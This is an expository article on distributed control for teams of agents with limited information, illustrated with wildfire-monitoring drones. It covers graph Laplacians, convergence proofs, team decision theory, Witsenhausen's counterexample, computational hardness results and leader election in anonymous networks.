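# Local control rules for groups of agents with limited information

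## Agents, local rules and limited information

A local control rule is a procedure by which one machine in a group picks its next action using only what it can sense, receive or remember. For example, a team of drones may have to watch the edge of a wildfire, which moves and may be many kilometres long. Each drone has only its own view of the ground and a little information from nearby drones. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, use this task to introduce the problem of designing a program for every drone to run so that the team as a whole surveys the fire well.

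Engineers call each decision-maker in such a group an agent. It can be a drone, a ground robot, a fixed sensor or a piece of software. The designer cares about a property of the group, such as how much of the fire's edge the agents are observing, but usually no single agent can measure that property.

The survey *Unmanned Aerial Systems for Wildland and Forest Fires* (2020) describes one rule for the task. Drones leave the base in pairs and fly round the perimeter in opposite directions. When two drones meet, they swap what they have recorded: the path flown, the current state of the fire's edge and the other drones encountered. Spacing the drones evenly round the perimeter cuts the delay before information reaches the base. But even spacing is a property of the whole team, and it is far from obvious that the drones will achieve it if they have to rely on chance meetings while the fire grows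 and some of them leave to refuel. Whether they do has to be proved or tested.

### Designing a rule and explaining a flock

Many animals coordinate in groups without a leader, and some of the mathematics of such groups is useful to both biologists and engineers. In *Motion Coordination with Distributed Information*, Martínez, Cortés and Bullo give the examples of fish schools, snow geese, migrating wildebeest and a species of tilapia whose males dig pits in the sand until the rims form a pattern of polygons. In each case, an animal appears to respond only to those closest to it.

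A biologist starts from a group's behaviour and looks for the rule that produces it. Several rules may reproduce the same flock in a simulation, so the biologist needs evidence from the birds to choose among them. A designer starts from the desired outcome and can use any rule that the machines can execute. However, the designer also has to show how good the outcome is, a question that hardly arises for a flock because nobody gave it a task. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that much of the research on networked systems has been explanatory, and that it does not give designers enough understanding of how a change in the individual rule changes the collective result.

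The designer can also choose each agent's objective. A traffic planner has to accept the interests drivers already have, but a drone's designer can give it any objective, including one that differs from the team's. Designers who work this way treat the agents as players in a game.

### What each limit withholds

The specification of who knows what, and when, is the information structure of the problem. Several quite different limits go into it.

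The most familiar limit on an agent's information is its sensing range. In the simulations of *Distributed Wildfire Surveillance with Autonomous Aircraft using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each aircraft gets a picture of the fire relative to its own position and heading, out to 500 metres. The picture is more detailed close by, and the far part of the fire front can appear with gaps. Actual ranges depend heavily on the instrument. Meighan, Kim and Dantsker (2026) collect typical figures in *HALO*, a paper on routing fleets of robots. Precise information from ordinary cameras degrades past 20 metres, while acoustic sensors may detect a target at 2 kilometres and thermal cameras at 8. A drone can therefore detect heat several kilometres away without detecting the shape of the fire there.

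Radio range is a separate limit. According to the same paper, links between small drones in large fleets typically reach from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres. Drones farther apart than that cannot share their observations or planned movements, so two of them may fly to the same gap.

A relative measurement gives the difference between two agents, such as one being 40 metres ahead of the other, without placing either on a shared map. *A comprehensive survey of research towards AI-enabled unmanned aerial systems* (2024) describes a method for tracking fire fronts that includes a control term based on the displacements to neighbouring drones, because those are easy to measure. A team can hold a shape using displacements alone, but it cannot work out where the shape is on the map.

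Anonymous agents run the same program and have no distinguishing names. This rules out instructions such as "the lower-numbered drone gives way". Two drones in exactly matching situations will also make matching moves unless the program includes some randomness.

An agent without memory cannot tell a stretch of fire edge it inspected a minute ago from one that no agent has visited. But old records mislead when the fire moves. Niu and Notomista (2026), in *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs*, therefore give each firefighting drone a temperature map whose certainty decays steadily with time. Each drone sends its own map to its neighbours but does not forward the maps it receives, so its observations reach only those neighbours.

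Bandwidth limits how much a message can hold and how often it can be sent. *Thermal–RGB Fusion for Micro-UAV Wildfire Perimeter Tracking with Minimal Comms* (Erkalkan, Topuz and Ak, 2025) describes a design in which a drone reduces the fire's outline to a short list of corner points and broadcasts it one to three times a second. The planned tests allow for losing up to 20% of packets. The paper leaves the measurements to a later study, so it is only an example of how to design for tightly limited bandwidth.

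When messages are delayed, an agent acts on its neighbour's past position. At the 15 metres per second that Erkalkan and colleagues plan for, with one message a second, a neighbour can be 15 metres from its last reported position, and any transmission delay adds to that distance. *An Overview of Recent Progress in the Study of Distributed Multi-agent Coordination* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2012) covers delay, the rounding of transmitted values, agents that update at different times and links that fail at random separately, with different results for each. A rule that works under one of these conditions may fail under another.

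### The neighbour graph and its Laplacian

A neighbour graph can represent many of these limits. It has a dot for each agent and a link between two agents if they can sense or hear each other. In *A Distributed Control Framework of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), for example, two drones that track a fire front are neighbours when they are within a fixed communication radius. A designer can also define links by line of sight, which suits cameras in a building. Links appear and disappear as the agents move, and some are one-way, as when a drone with a forward-facing camera follows another.

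The graph gives the word "local" an exact meaning. Martínez and colleagues call a rule distributed over a given graph if each agent's action can be computed from its own position and its neighbours' positions. This definition can exclude rules that seem local, such as one that requires a drone to know which other drones' territories touch its own. A drone's territory here is all the ground closer to it than to any other drone. Two drones in easy radio contact may be unable to work out whether their territories touch, because the place where they would meet might be far away and closer to a third drone that neither can detect.

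A graph is connected if a chain of links joins every pair of agents. If it splits permanently into two pieces, nothing observed in one piece can affect the other, whatever rule the agents follow. A weaker condition is often enough. A set of graphs that occur over time is jointly connected if their combined links form a connected graph. For example, the drones that circle a fire in opposite directions may never all be linked at one moment, but the links made as they meet over a full circuit can join them all.

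To calculate with a graph, engineers turn it into a matrix called the Laplacian. Its diagonal holds each agent's number of links, and every link contributes a −1 in the two matching off-diagonal places. Take three drones in a line, with drone 2 in the middle, linked to both of the others:

```
         1   -1    0
L   =   -1    2   -1
         0   -1    1
```

Suppose the drones estimate that the fire is spreading at 2, 4 and 9 metres a minute, respectively. Multiplying L by this list gives −2, −3 and 5. Each entry is the sum of the differences between one drone's value and its neighbours' values. Drone 1's entry, for instance, is 2 − 4, which does not involve drone 3's estimate. Every drone can compute its own entry from what its neighbours send, which is why the matrix appears so often in the study of local rules.

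The matrix also gives a single number for the disagreement in the whole group. If x is the list of estimates, then xᵀLx = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)², which here is 4 + 25 = 29. Martínez and colleagues call this the disagreement function. It is zero exactly when all linked agents agree, which in a connected graph means that all agents agree.

The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which some non-zero list x satisfies Lx = λx. For the three drones in a line, they are 0, 1 and 3. Zero is always an eigenvalue, because every difference vanishes when all agents hold the same value. Cutting the link between drones 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0 and 2, with a second zero because the graph is now in two pieces. Adding a link between drones 1 and 3 to the original line makes a triangle, with eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3. The second-smallest eigenvalue is therefore 0 for the broken network, 1 for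 the line and 3 for the triangle. *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (Rossi, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2021), an atlas of coordination methods, links this number to how fast agents on a fixed network reach agreement by averaging with their neighbours.

### Proving that a group settles

Most convergence proofs in the field use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the system runs. One variable is enough to show the method. Let x be a drone's distance from the point where it should be, positive on one side and negative on the other, and let the rule be to fly towards that point at a speed equal to the distance, so that dx/dt = −x. Choose V = x². Then

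dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2x²,

which is negative everywhere except at x = 0. V keeps falling for as long as the drone is out of place, and the drone ends up where it should be. Here one could simply solve the equation for the path. With fifty drones and links that come and go there is usually no hope of that, and an argument about V may still go through. The disagreement function is a natural candidate for V when the goal is agreement.

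The proof must show that V stays constant only at the states the designer wants, because a V that never rises could also stay constant while a drone hovers in the wrong place. Real agents also act in steps, so they can overshoot if each correction is too large. If a drone corrects a fraction a of its error x at each step, the new error is (1 − a)x, and V shrinks only when a is between 0 and 2. With a = 2.5, an error of 8 metres becomes −12, then 18. Acting on out-of-date measurements can cause similar growing overshoot.

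Niu and Notomista use a Lyapunov function, V, to control the drones as well as to analyse their behaviour. V measures the gap between where water is needed and where the team's water is. At each step, a drone computes the combination of flight speed and water flow that takes the least effort while making its local version of V fall fast enough. The optimization may relax this requirement when it conflicts with safety or battery limits, so V guides the drones but is not a proof that the fire will go out.

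### Four questions about any rule

Does the group settle, and if so, on what and how fast? What does each agent need to know for the rule to work?

The spacing between drones that patrol a fire's edge could oscillate forever, or it could converge with all the drones bunched on one side, which would be useless. The drones also need to organise quickly. In Niu and Notomista's simulations, a fire left alone consumes the forest and burns out after about 45 seconds, so a rule that takes a minute to organise the team would be too slow.

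A rule can need more information than it appears to. One that divides the perimeter by the number of drones is local only if something keeps every drone informed of that number. Niu and Notomista describe their controller as decentralised, and it mostly is, but the area too hot to fly over has to be broadcast to the whole team, or a drone may fail to find a safe path back to the charger. Ramaswamy and colleagues pose two questions for designers: which rule is best for a given level of information, and how much better could the group do with more?

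### For and against a central controller

The alternative to local rules is to send all the information to one computer that commands every agent. The objections to this are all practical. In principle, it can do at least as well as any local rule, because a central controller that received all the information in time could always command each agent to do what the best local rule would have made it do.

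One reason to use local rules is that central planning can become too slow as a team grows. Meighan and colleagues cite exact solvers that take more than an hour to plan routes for 10 robots and 100 tasks. Niu and Notomista built a central and a local version of their firefighting controller. With 10 drones, the central version needed 0.26 seconds per step, but a typical drone has about 0.1 seconds available. The local version's computing time stayed nearly constant as the team grew, because each drone solves only its own small problem.

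Central methods also require the most communication. Rossi and colleagues' 2021 atlas sorts methods by whether an agent sends messages to nobody, to one neighbour, to all its neighbours or to everyone, and central methods belong in the last class. Over a large fire, those messages may not get through. In an example from *HALO*, a drone flying a route planned at the base spots a new fire and must either go back to report it or carry on and leave the new fire for a second trip.

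A central station is also a single point of failure, and even a partly central design carries some of this risk. In Erkalkan and colleagues' scheme, the drones fly at set offsets from a leader, and another drone takes over if the leader has a problem. The researchers acknowledge that this handover reduces the risk but does not remove it.

Recent evidence suggests that designers lose less performance than they might fear by using local rules. Meighan and colleagues' local fleet kept its average finishing time within 4.8% of that of a fleet with unlimited range as more of the tasks were hidden from view, and it did better with 50 or 100 robots. But the unlimited-range fleet used a full-information version of the same learned method, which is not the best possible plan. Having less information cannot itself be an advantage, so the local fleet's better results must reflect some weakness in how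 the other fleet's method used its information.

In the firefighting comparison, the local controller suppressed the fire better than the central one in nearly all cases, over 100 simulated runs with teams of 2 to 10 drones. Niu and Notomista explain that their central controller looks for the move that takes the least effort from the team at each instant, so distant drones may stay still while nearer ones work, and small outlying fires go unattended until the main one is out. A drone under the local rule cannot rely on teammates, so it sets off at once. It also uses more water and battery, and in the middle phase, when most of the team was around the main fire, the central controller put that fire out faster. The waste is the result most likely to carry over to other tasks, since agents that cannot rely on each other tend to duplicate effort.

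Local rules are also harder to build. Cao and colleagues, who favour them, still say that doing without a central station makes a system's structure far more complex, and Rossi, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Review of Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior*, note that the more complex distributed algorithms have been slow to reach the field. Where communication links are good, engineers still often combine the data in one place. At a wildfire competition in Alaska in June 2026, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), the defence company Anduril fused the data from its towers and aircraft into one common picture and then sent the closest drone to the fire. Mouallem, in *How to win an XPRIZE*, reports that the system missed its first two test fires and that the company struggled to reconcile its machines' observations. Missed detections are weak evidence about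 who should give the orders, but they do suggest that the complete and timely picture on which the argument for central control rests is hard to get.

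## Decentralised decisions and the cost of not sharing information, from 1955

Economists were the first to work out what a group loses when its members do not pool their information. Jacob Marschak set out a theory of teams in 1955, with firms in mind. The members of a team, in this sense, share one goal, but each observes something different and has to act on that alone. They can agree on rules beforehand but cannot confer once they have made their observations.

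A small example shows how to put a price on this. Two drones are about to drop water on a fire according to a forecast. Let θ be the difference between the water the fire needs and the forecast amount, and let u₁ and u₂ be the changes that the drones make to their planned drops. Drone 1 measures y₁ = θ + v₁ and drone 2 measures y₂ = θ + v₂. The quantity θ and the two errors are independent and Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The team wants the smallest average value of

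(u₁ + u₂ − θ)² + u₁² + u₂²,

which penalises both missing the target and departing from the plan.

Suppose drone 2 follows the rule u₂ = a·y₂ for some number a. Half the variance in y₁ is error, so drone 1 should expect both θ and y₂ to be y₁/2. Its best reply is then u₁ = (1 − a)y₁/4. The two drones use the same rule when a = (1 − a)/4, which gives a = 1/5 and an average cost of 0.600. If they exchanged measurements, each would do best with u = (y₁ + y₂)/9, and the average cost would fall to 0.556. A radio link would therefore save the team 0.044, and isn't worth including if it costs more than that.

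Two rules that are best replies to each other can still make a poor pair, because changing both at once might help. Roy Radner proved in 1962 that this cannot happen in static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. If the cost is also quadratic and the random quantities are Gaussian, there is exactly one best set of rules, and every rule in it is linear, meaning that the action is a weighted sum of the observations. In *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality* (2008), Rotkowitz traces the main later result on linear rules back to this theorem.

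### Witsenhausen's counterexample

By the 1960s engineers also knew that linear rules are optimal for a single controller that acts repeatedly and remembers everything it has seen. Some conjectured that linear rules are optimal for any system with linear effects, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) disproved this with an example in which two controllers each act once.

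The system starts at a random number x₀, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁, so that x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second sees only y = x₁ + v, where v is Gaussian noise of variance 1, and subtracts u₂, so that x₂ = x₁ − u₂. The cost is the average of k²u₁² + x₂², so the controller with perfect information is penalised for the size of its action, while the one with the noisy measurement is not.

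Take k = 0.1 and σ = 10. If the first controller cancels x₀ completely, the cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If it does nothing, the second controller has to estimate x₁ through the noise, and the cost is just over 0.99. The best affine rules, which are linear rules plus a constant, barely improve on this. Two tie for best, with the first controller shrinking x₀ by about 1% in one and about 99% in the other. Both cost 0.99, matching the formula 1 − k² that Witsenhausen derived for kσ = 1.

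Suppose the first controller pushes x₀ to +10 if it is positive and to −10 if it is negative. The average squared push is 2σ²(1 − √(2/π)), or about 40.4, which contributes 0.404 to the cost. The second controller observes a number near +10 or −10 and only has to determine which. It errs only when the noise exceeds ten standard deviations, which adds less than 10⁻¹⁹ to the cost. The total is 0.404, well under half the cost of the best affine design.

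Witsenhausen remarked that this rule is far from optimal and that rules with more levels do better. For example, suppose the first controller moves x₀ to the nearest multiple of 8. It never has to push by more than 4, and the average squared push is about 64/12, so the cost of pushing is 0.053. The second controller also rounds what it sees to the nearest multiple of 8. It picks the wrong multiple about once in 16,000 times, which adds 0.004. The total is about 0.057, and the best affine cost is about 17 times as large. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, cite a proof by Mitter and Sahai that this ratio grows without bound for suitable sequences of k and σ.

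### Actions as messages

The rounding rule works because the first action both moves the system and lets the second controller infer where it is. Control theorists call this signalling. A drone without a radio could signal in the same way by flying only to a few agreed positions, spaced widely enough for a teammate with a poor camera to distinguish them.

Witsenhausen gave the trade-off an exact form. Fix any rule for the first controller and let the second respond as well as possible. The cost is then

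k² × (average of u₁²) + 1 − I,

where I is the Fisher information of y, the average squared slope of the logarithm of its probability density. Here I lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when y has one broad hump, as it does if the first controller does nothing, and close to 1 when y has well-separated peaks no wider than the noise. Rounding turns the hump into a row of peaks. The difficulty for the designer is that this cost is not convex, which means that a search which only ever moves downhill can stop at a poor rule. In early computer experiments Witsenhausen found signs of a large, possibly infinite, number of such stopping points.

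A designer who considers only Gaussian schemes may also misjudge the value of a communication link. Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust (2024), in *Joint Communication and Control*, study a version in which the controllers handle a long block of numbers instead of one. They add a feedback link that shows the first controller what the second has received. The link allows combinations of pushing cost and estimation error that are impossible without it, but it brings no gain when the designer restricts the scheme to jointly Gaussian variables.

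The counterexample depends on how the cost is defined. The cost x₂² equals (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)², which contains a product of the two actions. Lu and Li cite a theorem of Bansal and Başar under which linear rules are optimal in a family of such problems whenever that product is absent. It would be absent here if the second controller had to estimate x₀ instead of x₁, even though each controller would see the same information as before. Rotkowitz notes that linear rules are also optimal if the designer guards against the worst possible disturbance instead of the average. The best rules can therefore still be simple when information is withheld, but they are no longer guaranteed to be.

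### Is the optimal rule still unknown?

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but could not find one. For k = 0.1 and σ = 10, nobody has written one down since, although researchers have learned a good deal about its shape. Wu and Verdú prove in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* that the best first rule is strictly increasing. Any steps it has must therefore slope, which excludes the sign rule and the rounding rule because their steps are flat.

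Numerical searches have mostly used k = 0.2 and σ = 5. With these values, the best affine rules have a cost of 0.96, and the sign rule again has a cost of about 0.404. In *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) found rules with a cost of 0.16692462, the lowest known at the time, using a method that assumes nothing about the shape of the rules.

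Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, derive two linked integral equations for person-by-person optimal pairs of control rules, in which neither controller can lower the cost by changing only its own rule. They solve the equations numerically and prove that a solution exists and is unique. The uniqueness must depend on some restriction, because at k = 0.1 and σ = 10 the two tied affine designs are different person-by-person optimal pairs. Neither is the best pair, so solving the equations is not enough to identify the optimum.

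The most informative recent result is Lu and Li's, from October 2026. They found exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. For σ up to 1/2, a linear pair is optimal whatever the value of k. For larger σ, it is optimal only when k is at least

(2 − q)√(1 − q²), where q is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

At σ = 10 this threshold is about 1.995, so k = 0.1 is well inside the nonlinear region. Part of the proof uses signalling directly. Suppose that, far from zero, the first rule settles down to multiplying x₀ by a fixed number. Beyond some very distant point, it can be replaced with a rule that sends every x₀ to one agreed value that the second controller can recognise. Below the threshold the replacement has a lower cost, so the original rule was not optimal.

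It follows that, under an optimal rule below the threshold, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ keeps swinging between different limits as x₀ grows. Lu and Li conclude that no "tame" function can match an optimal first rule far from zero. Tame functions are a broad class that includes anything built from polynomials, roots and exponentials, but not functions that oscillate for ever. The optimal rule is still unknown, and this result helps explain why nobody has found a formula of the usual kind. The theorem concerns only exact optimality, so a simple staircase may still perform almost as well.

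### Partially nested structures

One repair is to let the second controller observe x₀ as well. It can then compute u₁ from the first controller's rule, and so determine x₁ exactly. The first controller can do nothing, the second can subtract x₀, and the cost is zero.

Yu-Chi Ho and K. C. Chu generalised this in 1972. In Rotkowitz's restatement, an information structure is partially nested if, for any agents i and j, whenever agent j's action can affect what agent i observes, directly or through other agents, agent i can deduce everything that agent j observed. With linear effects, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, a partially nested team has a unique optimal set of rules, and they are linear. This is because agent i knows agent j's observations and rule, so it can compute agent j's action and subtract the effect from its own measurement. What remains does not depend on anyone's action,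 so the team is static and Radner's theorem applies.

For example, in a row of drones along a fire, each drone's water drop might raise steam that changes what the drones downwind can see. The structure is partially nested if every drone passes on all its measurements, including those it has received, before the steam arrives. In general, information has to travel at least as fast as the effects of actions. Radio is much faster than steam, so the condition is easier to meet than it first appears. However, Niu and Notomista's firefighting drones do not forward the maps they receive, so they would fail the condition as soon as one drone's work affected another two links away.

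### Quadratic invariance

Ho and Chu's framework excludes loops. If one agent's action affects what a second agent sees, the second agent's action must not affect what the first sees. This suits decisions that each happen once but is awkward for machines that influence each other continuously. Michael Rotkowitz and Sanjay Lall found a condition that allows loops, called quadratic invariance, and published it in full in 2006. Let the matrix K turn measurements into actions, and let G describe how actions affect measurements. Let S be the set of all K that the information structure permits, with a zero wherever an agent lacks a measurement. The structure is quadratically invariant if KGK is in S for every K in S.

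Take a leader and a follower. The leader's movement affects both drones' measurements, while the follower's movement affects only its own. The follower receives the leader's measurement, but the leader does not receive the follower's:

```
K  =   a   0          G  =   p   0
       b   c                 q   r
```

Multiplying out KGK gives a zero in the top right corner whatever the six numbers are, so the condition holds. If the follower no longer receives the leader's measurement, b must be zero. The bottom left entry of KGK is then cqa, which is generally not zero, so the condition fails. Witsenhausen's problem has the same pattern.

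The product KGK represents routes from a measurement to one agent's action, then to a second measurement, then to another agent's action. Wherever such a route exists, the last agent must have direct access to the first measurement. For structures that only require certain entries of K to be zero, Rotkowitz gives a test that a computer can run entry by entry.

Quadratic invariance restores convexity. The system's response to disturbances depends on K through the nonlinear expression Q = K(I − GK)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so a direct search over K is unreliable. The response is linear in Q, so a designer would rather search over Q and recover K afterwards. Expanding the inverse gives Q = K + KGK + KGKGK and so on. Under quadratic invariance every term stays in S, so the information limits on K become the same limits on Q, and any local optimum of the search over Q gives the best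 linear rule.

This guarantee differs from Ho and Chu's, which is that no nonlinear rule can do better. Rotkowitz proved in 2008 that the two conditions are equivalent wherever both are defined. His proof largely answered a question raised in the 1968 paper about whether the existence of several local optima among affine rules is linked to affine rules not being optimal. The equivalence applies to information structures and need not hold for particular parameter values. For example, with k = 1 and σ = 10, Witsenhausen's problem has only one local optimum among affine rules, yet by Lu and Li's formula every optimal first rule is nonlinear.

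### How hard the general problem is

Outside these structures, several theorems limit what a computer search for the best rules can achieve. These limits concern the work of finding the rules, whereas limits from symmetry or distance remain however long the designer computes. The theorems apply to the hardest cases in a class, so a particular problem may still be easy.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1986 that the discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem, in which all the quantities take finitely many values, is NP-complete. A fast method that solved every instance would also solve many other problems, such as optimal route planning, for which nobody knows a fast method. The theorem does not cover the original Gaussian problem with one given k and σ, but it helps explain why attempts to solve such problems by computer had struggled.

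Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied agents that act over many steps. In their model, a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, the world has finitely many states and changes at random in response to the agents' joint action. Each agent gets its own partial observation at every step, and all of them share one reward. Finding the best joint rules for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-hard, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result, unlike the previous one, does not rest on an unproved assumption. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, note that in general the hardness extends to approximate solutions.

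The problem is hard partly because of the number of histories. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, an agent's rule has to give an action for 2,046 histories, and the best action for each depends on the other agent's whole rule. If the agents pool all their observations, the problem becomes that of a single agent with partial information. This is easier but still PSPACE-hard, which probably also rules out fast algorithms.

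In June 2026, *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) gave a still stronger kind of negative result. Yin considers a machine with finitely many states that produces a sequence of events. Two agents each see only some of the events. Each sends one bit, which can depend on everything it has seen, to a fusion centre with no memory. The centre outputs the exclusive-or of the bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). The designer wants the output to be 1 exactly when the sequence belongs to a given target set. Yin proves that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine and target, whether there are rules for choosing the agents' bits that achieve this.

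The proof uses an older problem about words, which is to decide whether a given list of two-way replacement rules, such as swapping "ab" for "ba", can turn a word α into a word β. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case. Yin builds a machine that behaves in one of three ways, and neither agent can see which.

- It shows both agents the same word, and the correct output is 0. The bits must match, so the two agents' rules amount to a single labelling of all words with 0 or 1.
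- It shows the agents two words that differ by one replacement, and the correct output is again 0. The label must therefore survive every replacement.
- It shows α to one agent and β to the other, and the correct output is 1. So α and β need different labels.

Suitable rules exist exactly when no chain of replacements connects α to β. An algorithm that decides whether such rules exist would therefore solve the word problem, which no algorithm can do.

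The result depends heavily on exclusive-or. If the centre outputs 1 only when both bits are 1, an output of 0 no longer forces the bits to match, so the proof fails. Algorithms exist for that rule and for the rule that outputs 1 when at least one bit is 1. They run in time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of agents. Yin extends the undecidability to supervisory control, fault diagnosis and fault prediction, always with exclusive-or. Engineers have had little reason to use exclusive-or in those problems, since it would block an event that both agents want to allow. The theorem also assumes that the agents can remember unlimited histories and that the output must always be correct. If the designer fixes the size of each agent's memory, a computer can in principle try every possible pair of rules.

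### Choosing what to share

Partial nesting depends on which agents share information with which others, so a natural approach is to let agents choose what to send and to optimise their messages and actions together. Liu and colleagues ask when this is computationally feasible, including for agents that learn their rules from data. They start with the information agents already share and add optional messages, which carry a cost. They call an information structure quasi-classical if each agent knows the information of every agent that influences it, a condition close to Ho and Chu's.

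If the starting structure is not quasi-classical, the problem is PSPACE-hard even under several helpful assumptions. Optional messages do not remove this difficulty, because when they are heavily penalised the agents can send too few to make the structure quasi-classical. More surprisingly, extra messages can stop a quasi-classical structure from being quasi-classical. If an agent uses private observations to decide what to send, the decision is itself a signal, as the first action was in Witsenhausen's problem. Finding the best rules is then NP-hard. Less obviously, difficulties can also arise when agents send messages about actions that have no effect on the world, or when observations are too poor for the other agents to detect an action's influence.

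Liu and colleagues exclude all three and also assume that the agents' combined observations are reasonably informative about the state. Under these conditions sharing preserves the quasi-classical structure, and for several examples they give algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The restriction on messages is serious in practice, because an agent may send private observations but must choose which ones using only what the whole team already knows. For example, a drone that spotted a new fire could not base a decision to call the others on that sighting.

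## What symmetry, distance and asynchrony rule out, from 1980

Computer scientists began to study the limits that come from symmetry and distance in 1980, when Dana Angluin asked how much the processors in a network must know about themselves and each other to do anything useful. One task Angluin considered was leader election, in which all the agents run the same program and exactly one must become the leader. The leader can then number the other agents, count them and assign them jobs.

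### Why identical agents cannot elect a leader

Put four drones in a ring around a fire, each with a link to the next drone on either side. They run the same deterministic program, start in the same state and act in rounds. In each round every drone sends messages, receives its neighbours' messages and computes a new state. The lecture chapter *Leader Election* sets out the proof as an induction:

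1. Before the first round, all the drones are in the same state.
2. If they are in the same state after round k, they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages.
3. Equal states and equal messages produce equal new states, so the drones still match after round k + 1.

If one drone declares itself leader, all four do so in the same round. Giving the drones more memory, longer messages or the size of the group would not prevent this.

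Uneven timing does not make the program work either. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* gives a version of the proof in which messages can take any length of time. After one drone takes a step, the others may all take the same step before anything else happens, which restores the symmetry. A correct program has to work under that schedule too.

The answer is different if agents read their neighbours' current states directly and only one agent acts at a time. Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, point out that two linked agents can then elect a leader, because the first to act changes its state before the second one looks. Four drones in a ring still cannot elect a leader, because opposite drones are not neighbours. If they act one after the other, both see the same thing and their states still match. Agents can be grouped in a similar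 way in every ring of composite size, but not in rings of prime size, for which Burns and Pachl later found a program that elects a leader.

### Breaking the tie with random numbers

In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh give each agent its own source of random numbers. Their simplest program assumes that the agents know the ring's size, *n*, and works in phases of *n* steps. Every agent starts active. When *a* agents are active, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, and each candidate sends a token once round the ring. Every agent counts the tokens that pass and so learns the number of candidates. If there is only one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase. If there are none, the active agents try again.

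With four drones, the first phase produces exactly one candidate with probability 27/64, or about 42%. The average number of phases is always below 2.72 and tends to 2.44 as the ring grows. The program could run for ever, but the probability is zero.

A program that isn't told the size of a ring can't be relied on to elect a single leader. Suppose such a program elects a leader on a ring of four drones, using some finite list of random numbers. In a large enough ring, long stretches of drones will almost certainly draw the same list, repeated over and over. The drones in the middle of each stretch will behave exactly as they would in the small ring, so two such stretches will produce two leaders. Itai and Rodeh also prove that agents can find the ring's exact size and stop, with a bounded chance of error, only if they already know the size to within a factor of two.

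*Leveraging Structural Knowledge for Solving Election in Anonymous Networks with Shared Randomness* (Chalopin and Godard, 2026) extends the analysis to arbitrary networks. If the agents know the exact size of the network, and at least one has a private random source, there is a program that never elects wrongly. If they know only an upper bound, the designer generally has to accept some chance of a wrong result. If they know nothing about the network, random numbers are not enough for a program that must also announce when it has finished. Chalopin and Godard also consider agents that share a random source. This is a realistic concern for robots, because a fleet built with the same random seed in every machine will draw the same numbers, which cannot break the tie between them.

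### Which networks permit election

Many networks are less symmetrical than a ring, and a deterministic program can use the differences. Masafumi Yamashita and Tiko Kameda worked out when these differences are enough. They relied mainly on the view, a tree of everything an agent could learn by exchanging messages. It records how many links the agent has, how many its neighbours have, and so on through the network, together with the number each agent uses for each of its own links. Two agents with the same view can never behave differently. *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks* (Kranakis, 1996) cites a proof that, among N agents, views that match to depth N − 1 match at every depth, so the infinite trees need not be compared in full.

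Agents with the same view form a group, and for any given numbering of the links, all the groups in a network have the same size. The largest group size over all numberings is the network's symmetricity. *Computing on anonymous networks. II. Decision and membership problems* (Yamashita and Kameda, 1996) deals partly with how to compute it. Agents that know N can elect a leader under every numbering exactly when the symmetricity is 1.

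For example, suppose the only links in a network connect each of two relay stations to each of three drones. Each station has three links and each drone has two, so no group can contain both a station and a drone. The common group size must therefore divide both 2 and 3, so it is 1, and election is possible even though the stations look interchangeable on a diagram. Boldi and colleagues give an example of the opposite, a network in which one agent has a unique position but no program can elect a leader, so a diagram of the network is a poor guide to whether election will work.

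### What an agent can learn in t rounds

Giving the agents distinct numbers removes the symmetry, since they can elect the one with the lowest number. But they still have to find out which agent that is, and a message crosses only one link per round. After t rounds, an agent's output can depend only on what was within t links of it at the start. If two networks are identical within that distance of an agent, it must do the same thing in both.

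In Nathan Linial's 1992 paper *Locality in Distributed Graph Algorithms*, the agents have distinct numbers and unlimited computing power, so distance is the only obstacle. One of their tasks is to colour a ring so that no two neighbours match. A fleet of drones faces the same problem when each drone needs a different radio channel from the drones next to it.

Suppose 100 drones form a ring and are numbered from 0 to 99 in any order. With two channels, the channels must alternate around the ring, so one drone's choice determines all the others. Two drones far apart cannot choose correctly until they can tell whether the number of drones between them is odd or even. *No Distributed Quantum Advantage for 3-Coloring Rooted Trees and 2-Coloring Even Cycles* (2026) gives a lower bound of n/2 − 1 rounds for a ring of n agents, which is 49 here, even if the agents exchange quantum messages and may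 fail with a small probability. After 50 rounds, every drone can have heard from the whole ring.

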